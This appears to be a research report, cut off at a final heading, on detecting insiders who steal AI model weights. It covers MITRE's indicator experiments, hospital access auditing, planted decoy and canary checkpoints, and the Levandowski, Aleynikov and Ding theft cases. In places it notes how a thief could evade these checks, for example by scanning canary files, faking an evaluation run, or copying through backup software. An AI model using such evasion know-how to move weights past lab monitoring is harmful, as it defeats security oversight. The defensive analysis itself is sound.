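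Another analysis pooled the 2018 and 2021 data, which covered 8,626 different kinds of activity. Malicious participants searched and collected differently from benign ones, and most of the indicators worked both on site and remotely. This is some of the best evidence that the differences are real, since the two studies took place three years apart in different working conditions. However, most of the indicators needed data from the employee's own machine, the kind a monitoring program collects, and could not be obtained from network traffic. A researcher's laptop might show little more than an open terminal window while all the copying happens on a cluster. To use comparable indicators, a lab would need equally detailed records from the cluster's machines.

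The last analysis tested whether the order of events matters. MITRE used n-grams, which are runs of consecutive items. In the researcher's session, "load, convert, copy" would be an n-gram of length three. MITRE generated 5,957,005 different sequences from about 8,000 activities already identified as indicators, but only 13 looked potentially useful for identifying malicious participants. It concluded that companies should look for risky activities that occur close together, in any order. It is still unclear how close together they need to be.

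The result contradicts an earlier commercial claim. Enterprise Security Tech's *MITRE and DTEX Systems Partner to Elevate Insider Risk Programs* (2022) reports that MITRE ran the 2021 study with DTEX, a company that sells monitoring software. DTEX's co-founder Mohan Koo said the research had found indicators and sequences that "appear in nearly every insider threat event", but he gave no figure for how often they appear in honest work.

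The 13 sequences are hard to interpret. With nearly six million candidates, a test that wrongly passed one useless sequence in 460,000 would be expected to produce about 13 by chance, and the summary doesn't say which test MITRE used. On the other hand, many of the candidates must have been rare, perhaps found in only one or two people's records, and no test could have shown those to be useful. Order may therefore matter somewhat more than the result suggests.

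The order of events in a checkpoint session probably won't help much to distinguish debugging from theft. The researcher had to load the checkpoint before she could convert it, and convert it before she could copy the result. A thief would have to follow the same order. Both would also perform the same combination of activities, so a lab would need evidence from outside that chain, such as the absence of any fault to investigate.

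### Unpublished error rates

MITRE has not released numbers showing how well its indicators work. MITRE's *Media & Publications* says the team keeps most of its research private because of its sponsors' sensitivities and to avoid helping adversaries. Its publication list, which runs to 2026, includes papers on the first experiment but no journal article on the 2018 or 2021 ones. Leaders of insider-risk programmes can request the indicators free of charge, so an AI lab could presumably obtain them and measure how often they appear in its own records.

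MITRE makes the strongest public claim on the page about its planned insider-threat framework, where it says that combinations of indicators achieved "exceedingly low false positive and miss rates" compared with approaches that use a single indicator. It gives no figures, and single indicators are a weak baseline. The 2021 experiment was also too small to show a very low false-positive rate among people doing the same task. If about 50 participants were benign and the combinations flagged none of them, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The recordings from the weeks before and after add some 300 person-weeks of everyday work, but they show how often the indicators appear when nobody is doing the task.

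Searching through thousands of activities can also produce false positives. If none of the 8,626 activities were related to intent, about 430 of them would still look significant in tests at the usual 5% level. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* calls its indicators "statistically significant" without saying whether the team corrected for this. The agreement between remote and on-site workers is reassuring, but a proper check would fix the indicators and their thresholds in advance and then test them on new people. Otherwise, a combination may look excellent partly because the researchers chose it to fit their participants.

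All the thieves were also acting, so they didn't risk prison or their careers, and they had been told what to steal and how long they had. Real thieves may be more careful, or may make mistakes under pressure that volunteers don't feel, so it isn't obvious which way this skews the results. The first experiment used only MITRE's own staff, and each of the later ones took place on a single corporate network. Some indicators may depend on how each organisation stored its documents.

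More recent MITRE material doesn't settle these questions. MITRE updated its catalogue of methods in 2026, and it now has 13 exfiltration techniques and 11 sub-techniques. The total of 24 is the same as in 2024, so the update seems to have reorganised the list without adding to it. According to the page, the team is still comparing the techniques with the log data. The same passage appears in MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Exfiltration*, an older version that dates the catalogue to 2020, so the statement may be out of date. In an overview of its programme, MITRE (2026) lists guidance on defensible thresholds, intended to help reduce false positives, as "coming soon". It also plans to study how companies can monitor "AI employees", which labs that use many agents already need to know.

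### Whether anyone used the copy

The clearest difference published so far is that dishonest participants collected documents in bulk, while honest participants synthesized what they read. This doesn't transfer directly to checkpoints, because an analyst can often work from a few pages of a document, whereas a researcher and a thief both need the whole model.

The 375 and 69 megabytes, however, were the amounts people handed over at the end. The equivalent for the researcher is whatever she produces from her copy, perhaps a chart, a table of test scores or a few changed lines of code. These results are small even though the file she copied is large. A thief's final product is the model itself, so the volume of data leaving the company still helps distinguish theft from debugging.

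The first experiment gives some support for checking whether a job later read the internal copy. The benign participants worked on the material they had gathered, while the malicious ones mostly passed it on. By analogy, an honest researcher should normally run the model she has converted, while a thief may leave it untouched until moving it.

A hypothetical example shows how much it might help to check whether a copy was ever run. Suppose a lab has 500,000 sessions a year, and 2,500 innocent sessions and all five thefts involve copying a whole converted model. Suppose also that 10% of the honest copies are never run, perhaps because the fault turned up elsewhere, and that 80% of the stolen ones are never run. The lab would then find about 250 unused honest copies and four unused stolen ones. The likelihood ratio for an unused copy is 8, and the odds that it was stolen are about 1 to 60.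 Those odds justify asking the person about the copy, but most of those asked would be innocent.

A thief could defeat this signal far more easily than the one in MITRE's experiment. Imitating a benign participant there would have taken hours of reading and summarising documents, whereas a thief can make a copied checkpoint look useful by running a standard evaluation on it, which might take one command. An investigator could also check whether the later work followed from the result. If the evaluation showed that the model was already giving bad answers at step 40,500, an honest researcher would probably test earlier checkpoints next, but someone who ran it for show would have no reason to. An AI agent could carry out a convincing investigation on a thief's behalf, though, so this kind of follow-up may not stay hard to fake for long.

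An insider who both debugs the checkpoint and steals the copy is harder to detect. MITRE gave each participant a single purpose, so its experiments provide little evidence about people with two. A rule that looks for unused copies would not flag this insider's copy, because it was used for debugging. The lab should instead account for every time something read the copy. If one evaluation job loaded 140 gigabytes and the storage log records 280 gigabytes of reads, something else read the equivalent of the whole model. It could be backup software or a second test, but the lab would have a specific event to explain.

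A lab could measure all this with its own version of the 2021 experiment. It could introduce the same fault into a training run for every participant, ask all of them to find it, and instruct some of them to steal a harmless substitute model as well. Both groups would have a real reason to copy the checkpoint. No lab appears to have published such a study. Even a fairly large one would give only a rough estimate. If five of 50 honest participants and 40 of 50 thieves left their copies unused, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19.

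## Tests of stated reasons and planted files

The detectors and experiments so far tried to infer a person's purpose from their actions. A lab can also use information that the session record lacks, by checking whether its other records contain a reason for an access and by planting files that nobody has a reason to open.

### How a hospital explains an access

Hospitals can't restrict access to patient records very tightly, because medical students may change departments every week and a doctor who can't open a record may be unable to treat the patient properly. Staff can therefore open many more records than they need, and the hospital looks for snooping afterwards. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, automated part of that search. They used a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, where 12,000 staff opened the records of 124,000 patients about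 4.5 million times.

Each log entry names a user and a patient. The software looks for a path through the hospital's other tables that starts at the patient and ends at that user. The simplest path goes through the appointment table:

access.patient = appointment.patient, and appointment.doctor = access.user

If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, both conditions hold, and the appointment explains why he opened her record. A longer path can go through a colleague. If Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, and Mike and Dave both work in paediatrics, that explains why Dave opened Bob's record. But the path has to end at the person who looked, so an appointment between Alice and a doctor unconnected to Dave doesn't explain why Dave opened her record.

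Fabbri and LeFevre began with four hand-written templates: the user had an appointment with the patient, had a visit with them, had produced a document about them, or had opened the same record before. These explained 90% of accesses, but nearly all of that 90% came from people reopening records. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, so only about 11% of accesses were first ones. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained about 11% of those first accesses, or little more than 1% of all accesses.

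One reason was that the hospital recorded appointments with doctors but not which nurses worked with them. The researchers filled this gap by grouping staff who tended to open the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another, in psychiatric care, included the medical students training there that week. With groups learned from the first six days, the templates explained over 94% of accesses on the seventh. Templates that the software found itself, using the groups along with laboratory, medication and radiology records, explained about 73% of that day's first accesses.

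In a week of 4.5 million accesses, the remaining 6% would be about 270,000, far too many to investigate individually. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology, health information management, and the nurses who help with intravenous lines. These staff serve the whole hospital. Similarly, the administrators who set off many of ELICIT's false alarms served a whole company.

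Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the templates explained accesses that had no real reason by making a fake log of random pairs of users and patients. With groups of one size, 93% of the accesses the templates explained were real. Adding the laboratory, medication and radiology records cut this to 66%, so the templates explained about one random pair for every two real accesses. Even this was an easy test, because a random employee and a random patient rarely have anything to do with each other, whereas a real snooper might look up a neighbour who is a patient on their own ward.

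The study didn't test the templates on confirmed snooping, so its 94% measures how much auditors could skip, not how much snooping the templates would detect. The same applies to the 95–99% that Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) advertises for a commercial version. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) still lists limited context and a lack of validated metrics among the gaps in this early research.

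### Matching the researcher's evening to other records

In a lab, the checkpoint corresponds to the patient, and a fault or an experiment corresponds to the appointment. A path for the 19:12 entry would run from the step-40,500 checkpoint to the training run, the error jump at step 41,000, a ticket for that fault, and then the researcher assigned to it. A path that stopped at the error jump would explain why somebody loaded the checkpoint, but not why that researcher did.

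These are the records that a lab could try to match:

| Other record | What a match explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failed job or error jump at step 41,000 | Why someone would load step 40,500 | Why it was this researcher |
| Ticket assigning her the fault | Why she loaded the checkpoint | Why she needed a full copy |
| Experiment entry naming layers 31 to 34 | The layer dump | The conversion and the copy |
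| Approved destination | Her permission to put the copy there | Why she wanted it there |
| Later evaluation run that read the copy | The conversion and the copy | Whether anything else read it |

The ticket and the later run are the strongest evidence in her favor, because the ticket connects the fault to her and the run connects the copy to a use. If both match, a reviewer could reasonably move on to another session. If everything matches except the later run, the session stays open, since the lab still has a complete, runnable model in a second storage area with no apparent use. The approved destination is the weakest match, because a thief staging the model there would match it equally well.

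The ticket should be older than the copy, and the evaluation should have read the file she made, not another copy of the same model. A lab could check the file with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Fabbri and LeFevre allow extra conditions of this kind in their templates, such as one event coming before another, but they left the automatic discovery of templates with these conditions to future work.

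A lab should probably drop the template that explained most of the Michigan accesses, "She has opened this file before", because it would clear a thief from the second visit onwards. Explanations should also expire. The researcher deleted her working copy at 22:30, but the version in the other storage area remained. That version has no purpose once the evaluation has finished, so anyone who reads it a week later should need a new reason.

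### Missing reasons, late reasons and real ones

The share of accesses left unexplained depends partly on how complete the records are. At Michigan, the shortest templates explained 13% of first accesses on the seventh day when they used only appointments, visits and documents, and 34% of the same accesses when they also used laboratory, medication and radiology records.

Research leaves more gaps in the record than hospital care does. Someone who wonders whether an odd result comes from layer 31 may dump the layer and inspect it, with no failed job, ticket or experiment entry to explain why. A lab could make people type a reason each time, but Fabbri and LeFevre point out that this places a large burden on users. Busy researchers and thieves alike would soon type "debugging" every time. It would be better for the software that launches jobs to record the run, the input checkpoint and the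 output files automatically.

Reasons written after the copy was made are harder to judge, because a good engineer may fix the run first and write the ticket the next morning, while a thief may write one after hearing that security is asking questions. The lab can still compare a late explanation with records that its author couldn't have changed, such as the training run's error log. If the log shows a jump at step 41,000, the fault was real, but the copy may still have been made for another reason.

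The most serious failure is a thief with a genuine project, for whom every record in the table would match honestly.

Michigan's figure for first accesses is the fairer comparison because the copy at 21:05 created a new file. The earlier example assumed 2,500 innocent whole-model copies and five thefts a year. If matching explained 73% of the innocent copies, 675 would remain unexplained. If three of the five thefts also lacked an explanation, about one in 226 of the unexplained copies would be a theft, and the likelihood ratio would be only 2.2. If all five thieves had genuine projects and their copies matched as often as anyone else's, the ratio would be 1. A lab that reviewed only unexplained copies would then miss 73% of the thefts, and the lack of an explanation would not help it identify the rest.

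Matching could still save reviewers a lot of time. A match should lower a copy's priority, but reviewers should check where the copy goes next even when it matches.

### Checkpoints that nobody needs

A planted file avoids the problem of missing paperwork, because no honest task requires the file. *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea in computing to Cliff Stoll, who planted bogus classified documents with alarms attached to catch an intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The authorities eventually caught a German hacker who had been selling secrets to the KGB.

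NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a version for model files. It relies on a well-known weakness in pickle, a Python file format that many machine-learning tools have used for models. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. Attackers use this to spread malware, and NVIDIA's team used it to set an alarm:

1. The defender registers a unique internet hostname that nothing else uses.
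2. A script adds code to a model file that looks up this hostname. The model otherwise works as before.
3. The defender puts the file somewhere authorised users are unlikely to go, such as a private repository, under a tempting name. NVIDIA's example is "super_secret_model.pkl".
4. When someone loads the model, their computer looks up the hostname, and the monitoring service sends an alert.

The alarm can go off after the file has left the company, when most of the lab's own logs no longer help. But copying the file or loading it offline doesn't trigger the alarm, and a careful thief could scan the file for executable code before loading it. NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which store weights without executable code, so a lab that follows this advice can't use the trick in its main format.

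A lab can instead monitor the planted file with separate software. *Koney* (2025) describes a tool that does this on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of computers. The defender specifies the planted file's path and contents, and the tool watches for attempts to open it. This method works with any file format and can catch the thief while the file is still inside the lab.

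A planted file can be useful even if most thieves never open it. The lab in the earlier example has five thefts in 500,000 sessions a year. If someone opens a fake checkpoint in 30% of thefts but in only one innocent session in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 30,000. Over a year the lab would expect 1.5 true flags and five false ones, so nearly one flag in four would be real. The earlier detector caught 90% of thefts, but only one in 1,100 of its flags was real.

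The innocent rate is the weak point in this calculation. NVIDIA says that well-placed canaries have few false positives, but gives no trial results, and nobody appears to have published a trial of planted checkpoints. The closest recent research covers other defenses. *InferD* (2026) imitates the servers that run models, *Let Them Steal* (2026) targets people who copy a model by asking it questions, and *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) detects marked documents when someone submits them to an AI service.

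### The Columbia decoy experiments

The best measurements come from Columbia University, where researchers planted fake documents on personal computers. *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) reports two experiments on masqueraders, people who use someone else's account or computer, rather than on insiders using their own.

The first measured accidental openings. Fifty-two computer science students placed fake tax returns, medical records and similar documents on their own computers, and a monitor ran for about a week. In the second, 40 volunteers played intruders looking for valuable information on an unfamiliar computer, and every one of them opened at least one decoy within ten minutes. The results by number of decoys were:

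| Decoys on the computer | Accidental openings by 13 owners in a week | Intruders detected | Average time to detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 10 of 10 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 10 of 10 | 1.3 minutes |

Combining the two experiments gives a rough likelihood ratio. If each owner used their computer for 40 hours that week, the 13 owners with ten decoys had 3,120 ten-minute periods between them and opened a decoy in at most two. Every intruder opened one within ten minutes, so the ratio is about 1,560. With 40 decoys it could be as low as 130. The extra decoys caught no more intruders, although having at least 20 caught them sooner. Ben Salem recommends 20 as the best compromise.

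More decoys also didn't help when an intruder looked in an unexpected place. The two slowest detections took about ten minutes, on computers with 40 and 30 decoys. One of these intruders was mainly interested in online banking and ignored the documents folder, where most of the decoys were. Over the whole experiment, nine of the 40 decoy locations attracted no intruders. The most popular files were in folders on the desktop.

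Ben Salem also compared groups of ten people who used a supposed coworker's computer for malicious, benign or neutral reasons. The malicious group opened an average of nine decoys each. The thesis gives an average of zero for the neutral group and 0.05 for the benign group, though 0.05 can't be exactly right because a single opening among ten people would make the average 0.1. The malicious group opened far more decoys either way, but its members were searching for things to steal, which the researcher in the example wouldn't need to do.

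A later study with 160 ordinary users, *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling* (Voris, Song and colleagues, 2019), combined decoys with a model of each user's behaviour. It reports that the system detects an intruder within 15 minutes with 95% accuracy, with at most one false positive per 40 hours of use. Slides on the study, *Active Authentication* (Stolfo, Voris and Ben Salem, 2014), show that these figures rest on three-minute checks, each of which caught an intruder only 51% of the time at that false-alarm limit. The chance of missing an intruder in all five checks over 15 minutes would be about 3% if the checks were independent, but someone whose behaviour resembles the owner's in one check will probably still resemble it in the next. Across 1,000 researchers each working a 40-hour week, the false-alarm limit would also allow up to 1,000 false positives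 a week.

### Indexers, backups and curious colleagues

In the Columbia experiments, software set off some of the false alarms. Decoys in the music folder did badly, probably because media players opened every file there to check whether it was a song. In *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues tested a monitor on 108 decoys among 2,000 normal PDF files. It detected every decoy loaded into memory, including those loaded by the antivirus scanner. The researchers expected backup software to cause similar false alarms.

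Many routine programs at a lab can open a planted fake checkpoint. An indexing job may read the start of every model file to build a catalogue, and a backup reads each file in full. A bulk evaluation script may load and run every checkpoint in a folder, which closely resembles using a stolen model. If these programs run under staff accounts and open the fake in one session in 1,000, the likelihood ratio in the earlier example falls from 30,000 to 300, and only about one flag in 330 is a real theft.

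A lab that ignores known programs could miss a thief who uses the backup system to make the copy. Telling those programs to skip the fake checkpoint would show anyone who can read their settings which checkpoint to avoid. The lab could instead keep flagging all access to the fake and grade each flag by what happened next. Reading a file's header is weak evidence of theft, copying all 140 gigabytes is stronger, and sending the copy to an outside address is very hard to explain innocently.

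Honest colleagues will open a planted file too. A name like "super_secret_model.pkl" would tempt plenty of them, and someone clearing disk space might load an unlabelled checkpoint to find out what it is. The owners in the Columbia study opened some decoys even though they had placed and named the files themselves, and a lab's staff wouldn't know which files to avoid.

Voris, Boggs and Stolfo suggested writing decoys in a language the organisation doesn't use, with enticing names left untranslated. Staff would recognise the documents as fake, but an outsider might not. The method relies on staff knowing something the thief doesn't, and a thief who is an employee would recognise any hint that her colleagues would.

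Ben Salem argues that opening a decoy is enough to incriminate a masquerader, who should not be on the computer at all, but proves less about an insider with legitimate access. The thesis does not cover attackers who know about the decoys.

*Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling*, a 2023 survey, says that nobody had yet measured how well such decoys work against insiders, who probably know about them. *Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) describes at least a partial exception, an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers with legitimate access to a list of loan requests. The students earned a commission for approving loans, and a larger one if they broke the rules by sending the customer to a private lender. When 20% of the requests were fake, the fakes led to the detection of all the diverted loans.

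That result depends on people stealing repeatedly. If a thief picks entries at random from a list that is 20% fake, the chance of hitting at least one fake is 89% after ten picks but only 20% after one. A weight thief needs only one file, and an insider doesn't have to pick it at random.

The lab could plant a fake checkpoint among the real ones from her training run. This is risky because recovery software often loads the newest checkpoint after a crash and might restart the run from the fake. She might also notice a save that doesn't appear in the training log. Fakes are safer in archives and unused storage, where they could catch an intruder with a stolen password or an employee looking for models outside their own project. The researcher in the example would have no reason to go there, whether she was debugging or stealing.

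NVIDIA also mentions putting the same code in a real model to track every load. An alert from a computer outside the lab would then be strong evidence that a copy had left the lab, even if the thief had taken it from her own project. But this would only work while the file kept its original format. If the researcher's conversion at 20:25 produced a safetensors file, that file would contain the weights but not the tracking code.

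## What investigators relied on in real cases

The best evidence on real investigations comes from court cases, because no lab has described a theft discovered through a planted checkpoint or a missing fault report. No court appears to have found an insider guilty of stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest cases involve circuit designs, trading software and notes on AI chips, and in each, an employee copied material they were authorized to open.

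Company systems recorded most of the copying as it happened, but other facts made it look like theft. In one case, the employer learned of those facts 19 months after the copying began.

### Fourteen thousand files at Waymo

Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was still a project inside Google in 2015. Anthony Levandowski ran its team working on lidar, the laser sensors a car uses to detect its surroundings. On 11 December 2015 he downloaded more than 14,000 files from the server where the hardware engineers kept their designs. He resigned the next month and set up a company called Otto, which Uber bought in August 2016 for about $680 million.

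When a lawyer for Google asked staff about Levandowski's download in 2016, one engineer wrote that it "doesn't ring the alarm bells for me". In his emails, which Gizmodo quotes, he called the files "low-value" and said the team had even considered hosting them outside Google. He noticed that the download wasn't routine for Levandowski, a senior manager who had used the server only once. But he guessed that Levandowski had hoped to do some engineering himself, or wanted to see how a component was coming along.

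Courthouse News, which covered the later trial, identifies him as Sasha Zbrozek, who had designed the server. In another message he objected to the investigation. "We all do full checkouts," he wrote, and he was uncomfortable that lawyers were treating one as suspicious.

A full checkout copies everything on the server, so a colleague with an innocent reason would also have ended up with 14,000 files. The researcher's 140 gigabytes likewise reflect only the size of the model.

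The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017) describes what else Levandowski did around that time. The right-hand column adds a possible innocent reason for each step.

| Date | Event | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | Installs the server's software on his work laptop and downloads 9.7 gigabytes | To look at the designs |
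| 14 December | Attaches a portable storage device for about eight hours | To back up the laptop |
| 18 December | Reformats the laptop with a new operating system | To fix or upgrade it |
| 4 and 11 January 2016 | Exports six documents to a personal device | To work from home |
| 27 January | Resigns without notice | To take a better job |

Each reason is plausible alone, but they are hard to reconcile. If Levandowski wanted to look at the designs for his work at Waymo, he had little reason to wipe them off his work laptop a week later. The best innocent explanation for the whole sequence is probably that he had already decided to leave and was tidying up, but that doesn't explain why he downloaded the designs.

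The strongest evidence of purpose came from conversations and emails. In the summer of 2015 Levandowski told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that Uber would be interested in buying the lidar team. On 5 January he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at his new company. A week later, Uber executives emailed each other about a list of milestones for him to review.

The files were downloaded, the storage device was connected and the laptop was wiped within one week, but Waymo only began investigating the following summer, after several employees had left to join Levandowski. A Google forensic engineer found the download around October 2016, ten months after it happened. In December, someone at a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email with drawings of a circuit board for Uber, and Waymo thought the board closely resembled its own. Waymo sued Uber in February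 2017.

Waymo told Gizmodo that the engineer, Zbrozek, wrote his emails before that message arrived and before the company knew Levandowski had tried to hide the download. So Zbrozek may have judged the checkout correctly on the facts he had. His answer was good evidence of how common full checkouts were, but he couldn't know what Levandowski had done with the files.

Exporting files shortly before moving to a rival proves little by itself, as the cases of two other employees show. Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager, exported five documents from Google Drive in June and July 2016, and Radu Raduta, an engineer, exported three in July. Both then left for Otto. Kshirsagar swore that he had exported his documents for his job at Waymo and had taken no copies with him. Judge William Alsup contrasted this with Levandowski, for whom Uber offered no such statement. A detector for that pattern would have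 flagged all three men.

In his 2017 order in the civil case, Alsup found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files. He also found that some of Waymo's 121 claimed trade secrets didn't qualify, and that Waymo had traced few of the 121 into Uber's technology. The companies settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million.

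The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, one for each file. The first 26 files came from the well-known download and the other seven from Google Drive. He pleaded guilty only to the last count, which concerned a planning document called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015" that he had exported on 11 January. According to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. He also admitted downloading thousands of project files to his personal laptop.

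In August 2020, Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and called his offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Levandowski was to begin his sentence once the pandemic eased, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

### Aleynikov's last day at Goldman Sachs

Sergey Aleynikov wrote high-frequency trading software at Goldman Sachs. He resigned in April 2009 to build a similar system at a new firm, Teza, for about three times his salary of $400,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Former Goldman Sachs Computer Programmer* (2010) alleges that from about 5:20 p.m. on 5 June, his last day, he encrypted large parts of the trading code and sent them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and his command history. Prosecutors also alleged that he had been emailing code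 to himself throughout his two years at Goldman Sachs.

Aleynikov didn't deny the upload. *Ex-Goldman Programmer Detailed His Code Downloads to FBI Agent* (Glovin and Scheer, 2009) describes his statement to the FBI, in which he said he had been trying to collect open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt. He said he had worked on the files before and had used the same outside server several times, and that he realised he had taken more than he intended only when he opened the files later. He also said he had shared Goldman's code with nobody and had signed an agreement with Teza not to bring any unlicensed software.

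One change in the statement could support either side. Aleynikov began to write that he had used that server because Goldman's security policy didn't block it. He crossed out the part about the policy and added that he had wanted to inspect the work later in "a more usable environment". He may have been correcting a careless sentence or removing an admission that sounded incriminating.

The deleted command history is usually the most damaging detail in accounts of the case. The journalist Michael Lewis wrote about it in a 2013 article for *Vanity Fair* and in his book *Flash Boys* (2014). Aleynikov told Lewis that he cleared the history out of habit, because his commands could include passwords that others on the system could read. Lewis also invited people who knew the trading business to question Aleynikov over dinner, and they found his account convincing. They thought a thief would have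 taken the bank's trading strategies, which Aleynikov had left behind.

An investigator could test parts of Aleynikov's account. If he cleared his history out of habit, older logs should show him doing it on ordinary days too. If he was collecting open-source work, most of the archive should be open source. A lab would learn more from these checks than from arguing over whether deletion looks guilty in general. The deletion failed to hide anything, because Goldman's systems kept a record of the commands. Prosecutors said his attempt to delete them first drew the bank's attention.

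Aleynikov was arrested within a month of his last day at Goldman, but the court proceedings lasted almost nine years. In December 2010 a federal jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and transporting stolen property, and a judge sentenced him to just over eight years in prison. He had served about a year when an appeals court threw out both convictions in February 2012. The court held that code sent over the internet was not "goods" under the stolen-property law, and that the trade-secrets law, as then written, didn't cover a system Goldman built for its own use.

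New York prosecutors then charged him under state law. In 2015 a jury found him guilty on one count, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. An appeals court restored it in 2017, and in May 2018 the state's highest court upheld the conviction, ruling that code stored on a server's drive is a "tangible" copy. The courts disagreed mostly about the wording of statutes, while the facts about the upload stayed much the same. A lab therefore shouldn't treat an acquittal as proof that a flag was wrong, or a conviction as proof that the log alone would have been enough.

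### Linwei Ding's notes at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, kept a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself on getting along with colleagues in the notes application on his work laptop, according to The Wire China. The application also held text and screenshots from confidential documents about the chips and networks Google uses to train AI models. Ding worked on those systems, so he had a good reason to read the documents and some reason to make notes on them.

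On 21 May 2022 Ding turned 129 of the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to the government's figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

The timing of the engineer's uploads relative to his business dealings was much better evidence of what the notes were for than the number of pages. The uploads themselves did not show their purpose, and his lawyers said he wanted to remember what he had worked on. But in the month of the first upload, he had a video call with the chairman of a Chinese start-up, which offered him the job of chief technology officer in June. By 2023 he was founding his own company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*,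 he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors also argued he uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

Google questioned Ding before it knew any of this. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. In a video interview on 8 December, Ding told an investigator that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case.

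Ding took that call at one in the morning in China, where he was raising money for his start-up. About three weeks later, Google learned from someone outside the company that he had presented the start-up to investors in Beijing. Security staff then went through the logs from his work laptop and found hundreds of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024.

Google's logs had held the evidence for up to 19 months, and at the trial its security staff explained why nobody had seen it. Their systems collect about three trillion data points on employee activity every day, including six million records of uploads and downloads. Even if each of the 129 files on 21 May 2022 counted as a separate record, they would have made up only about one in 46,500 of that day's upload and download records. Google's software for spotting confidential uploads also relied on details such as a document's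 author and original folder, which were lost when Ding copied the text into his notes.

Google missed a third clue because it didn't compare badge records with laptop locations, which were in separate systems. Ding had asked his intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was in China, so his badge and laptop appeared to be on different continents. The swipes are a weaker sign of concealment than they seem, because the intern testified that it was not uncommon for colleagues to swipe in for each other after Google ordered staff back to the office.

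A detector that looks for people reading outside their field, such as Google's Facade, would probably have missed Ding too, because the documents concerned his job. His lawyers pointed out that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case.

The December interview may be the most useful part of this case for a lab. The flag on the 66 files was correct, and Google acted on it, but the investigator then cleared Ding largely on his own word. Searching his earlier uploads would have been a better test than a signed statement, and that search took little time once there was a tip.

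In January 2026, a jury deliberated for less than three hours before convicting Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria denied him a new trial in June, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), but put off ruling on the intent-or-knowledge requirement. On 20 August he overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

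Ding had finished uploading in April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing before the ruling, Judge Chhabria said he found it "very hard" to infer from Ding's conduct that autumn that he had already intended in April to benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that Ding had by that autumn "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes Chhabria calling it a "rare criminal trial" in which a jury convicted without sufficient evidence on one element.

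An investigator at a lab could easily make the same mistake. If the researcher in the example joined a rival six months after her evening of debugging, the 21:05 copy would look suspicious, even though she might not have been thinking of leaving when she made it. Her move would be a reason to check whether the copy is still there and who has read it, but it would be weaker evidence of what she intended that night.

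On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the recommended range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026). By October he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

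Ding's trial also complicates the idea that an unused copy suggests theft. Prosecutors had no evidence that he opened the notes after uploading them or passed them to anyone, and his lawyers presented this as a sign of innocence. An employer usually can't see whether someone used a copy in their personal account, and that lack of evidence helps the accused.

### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

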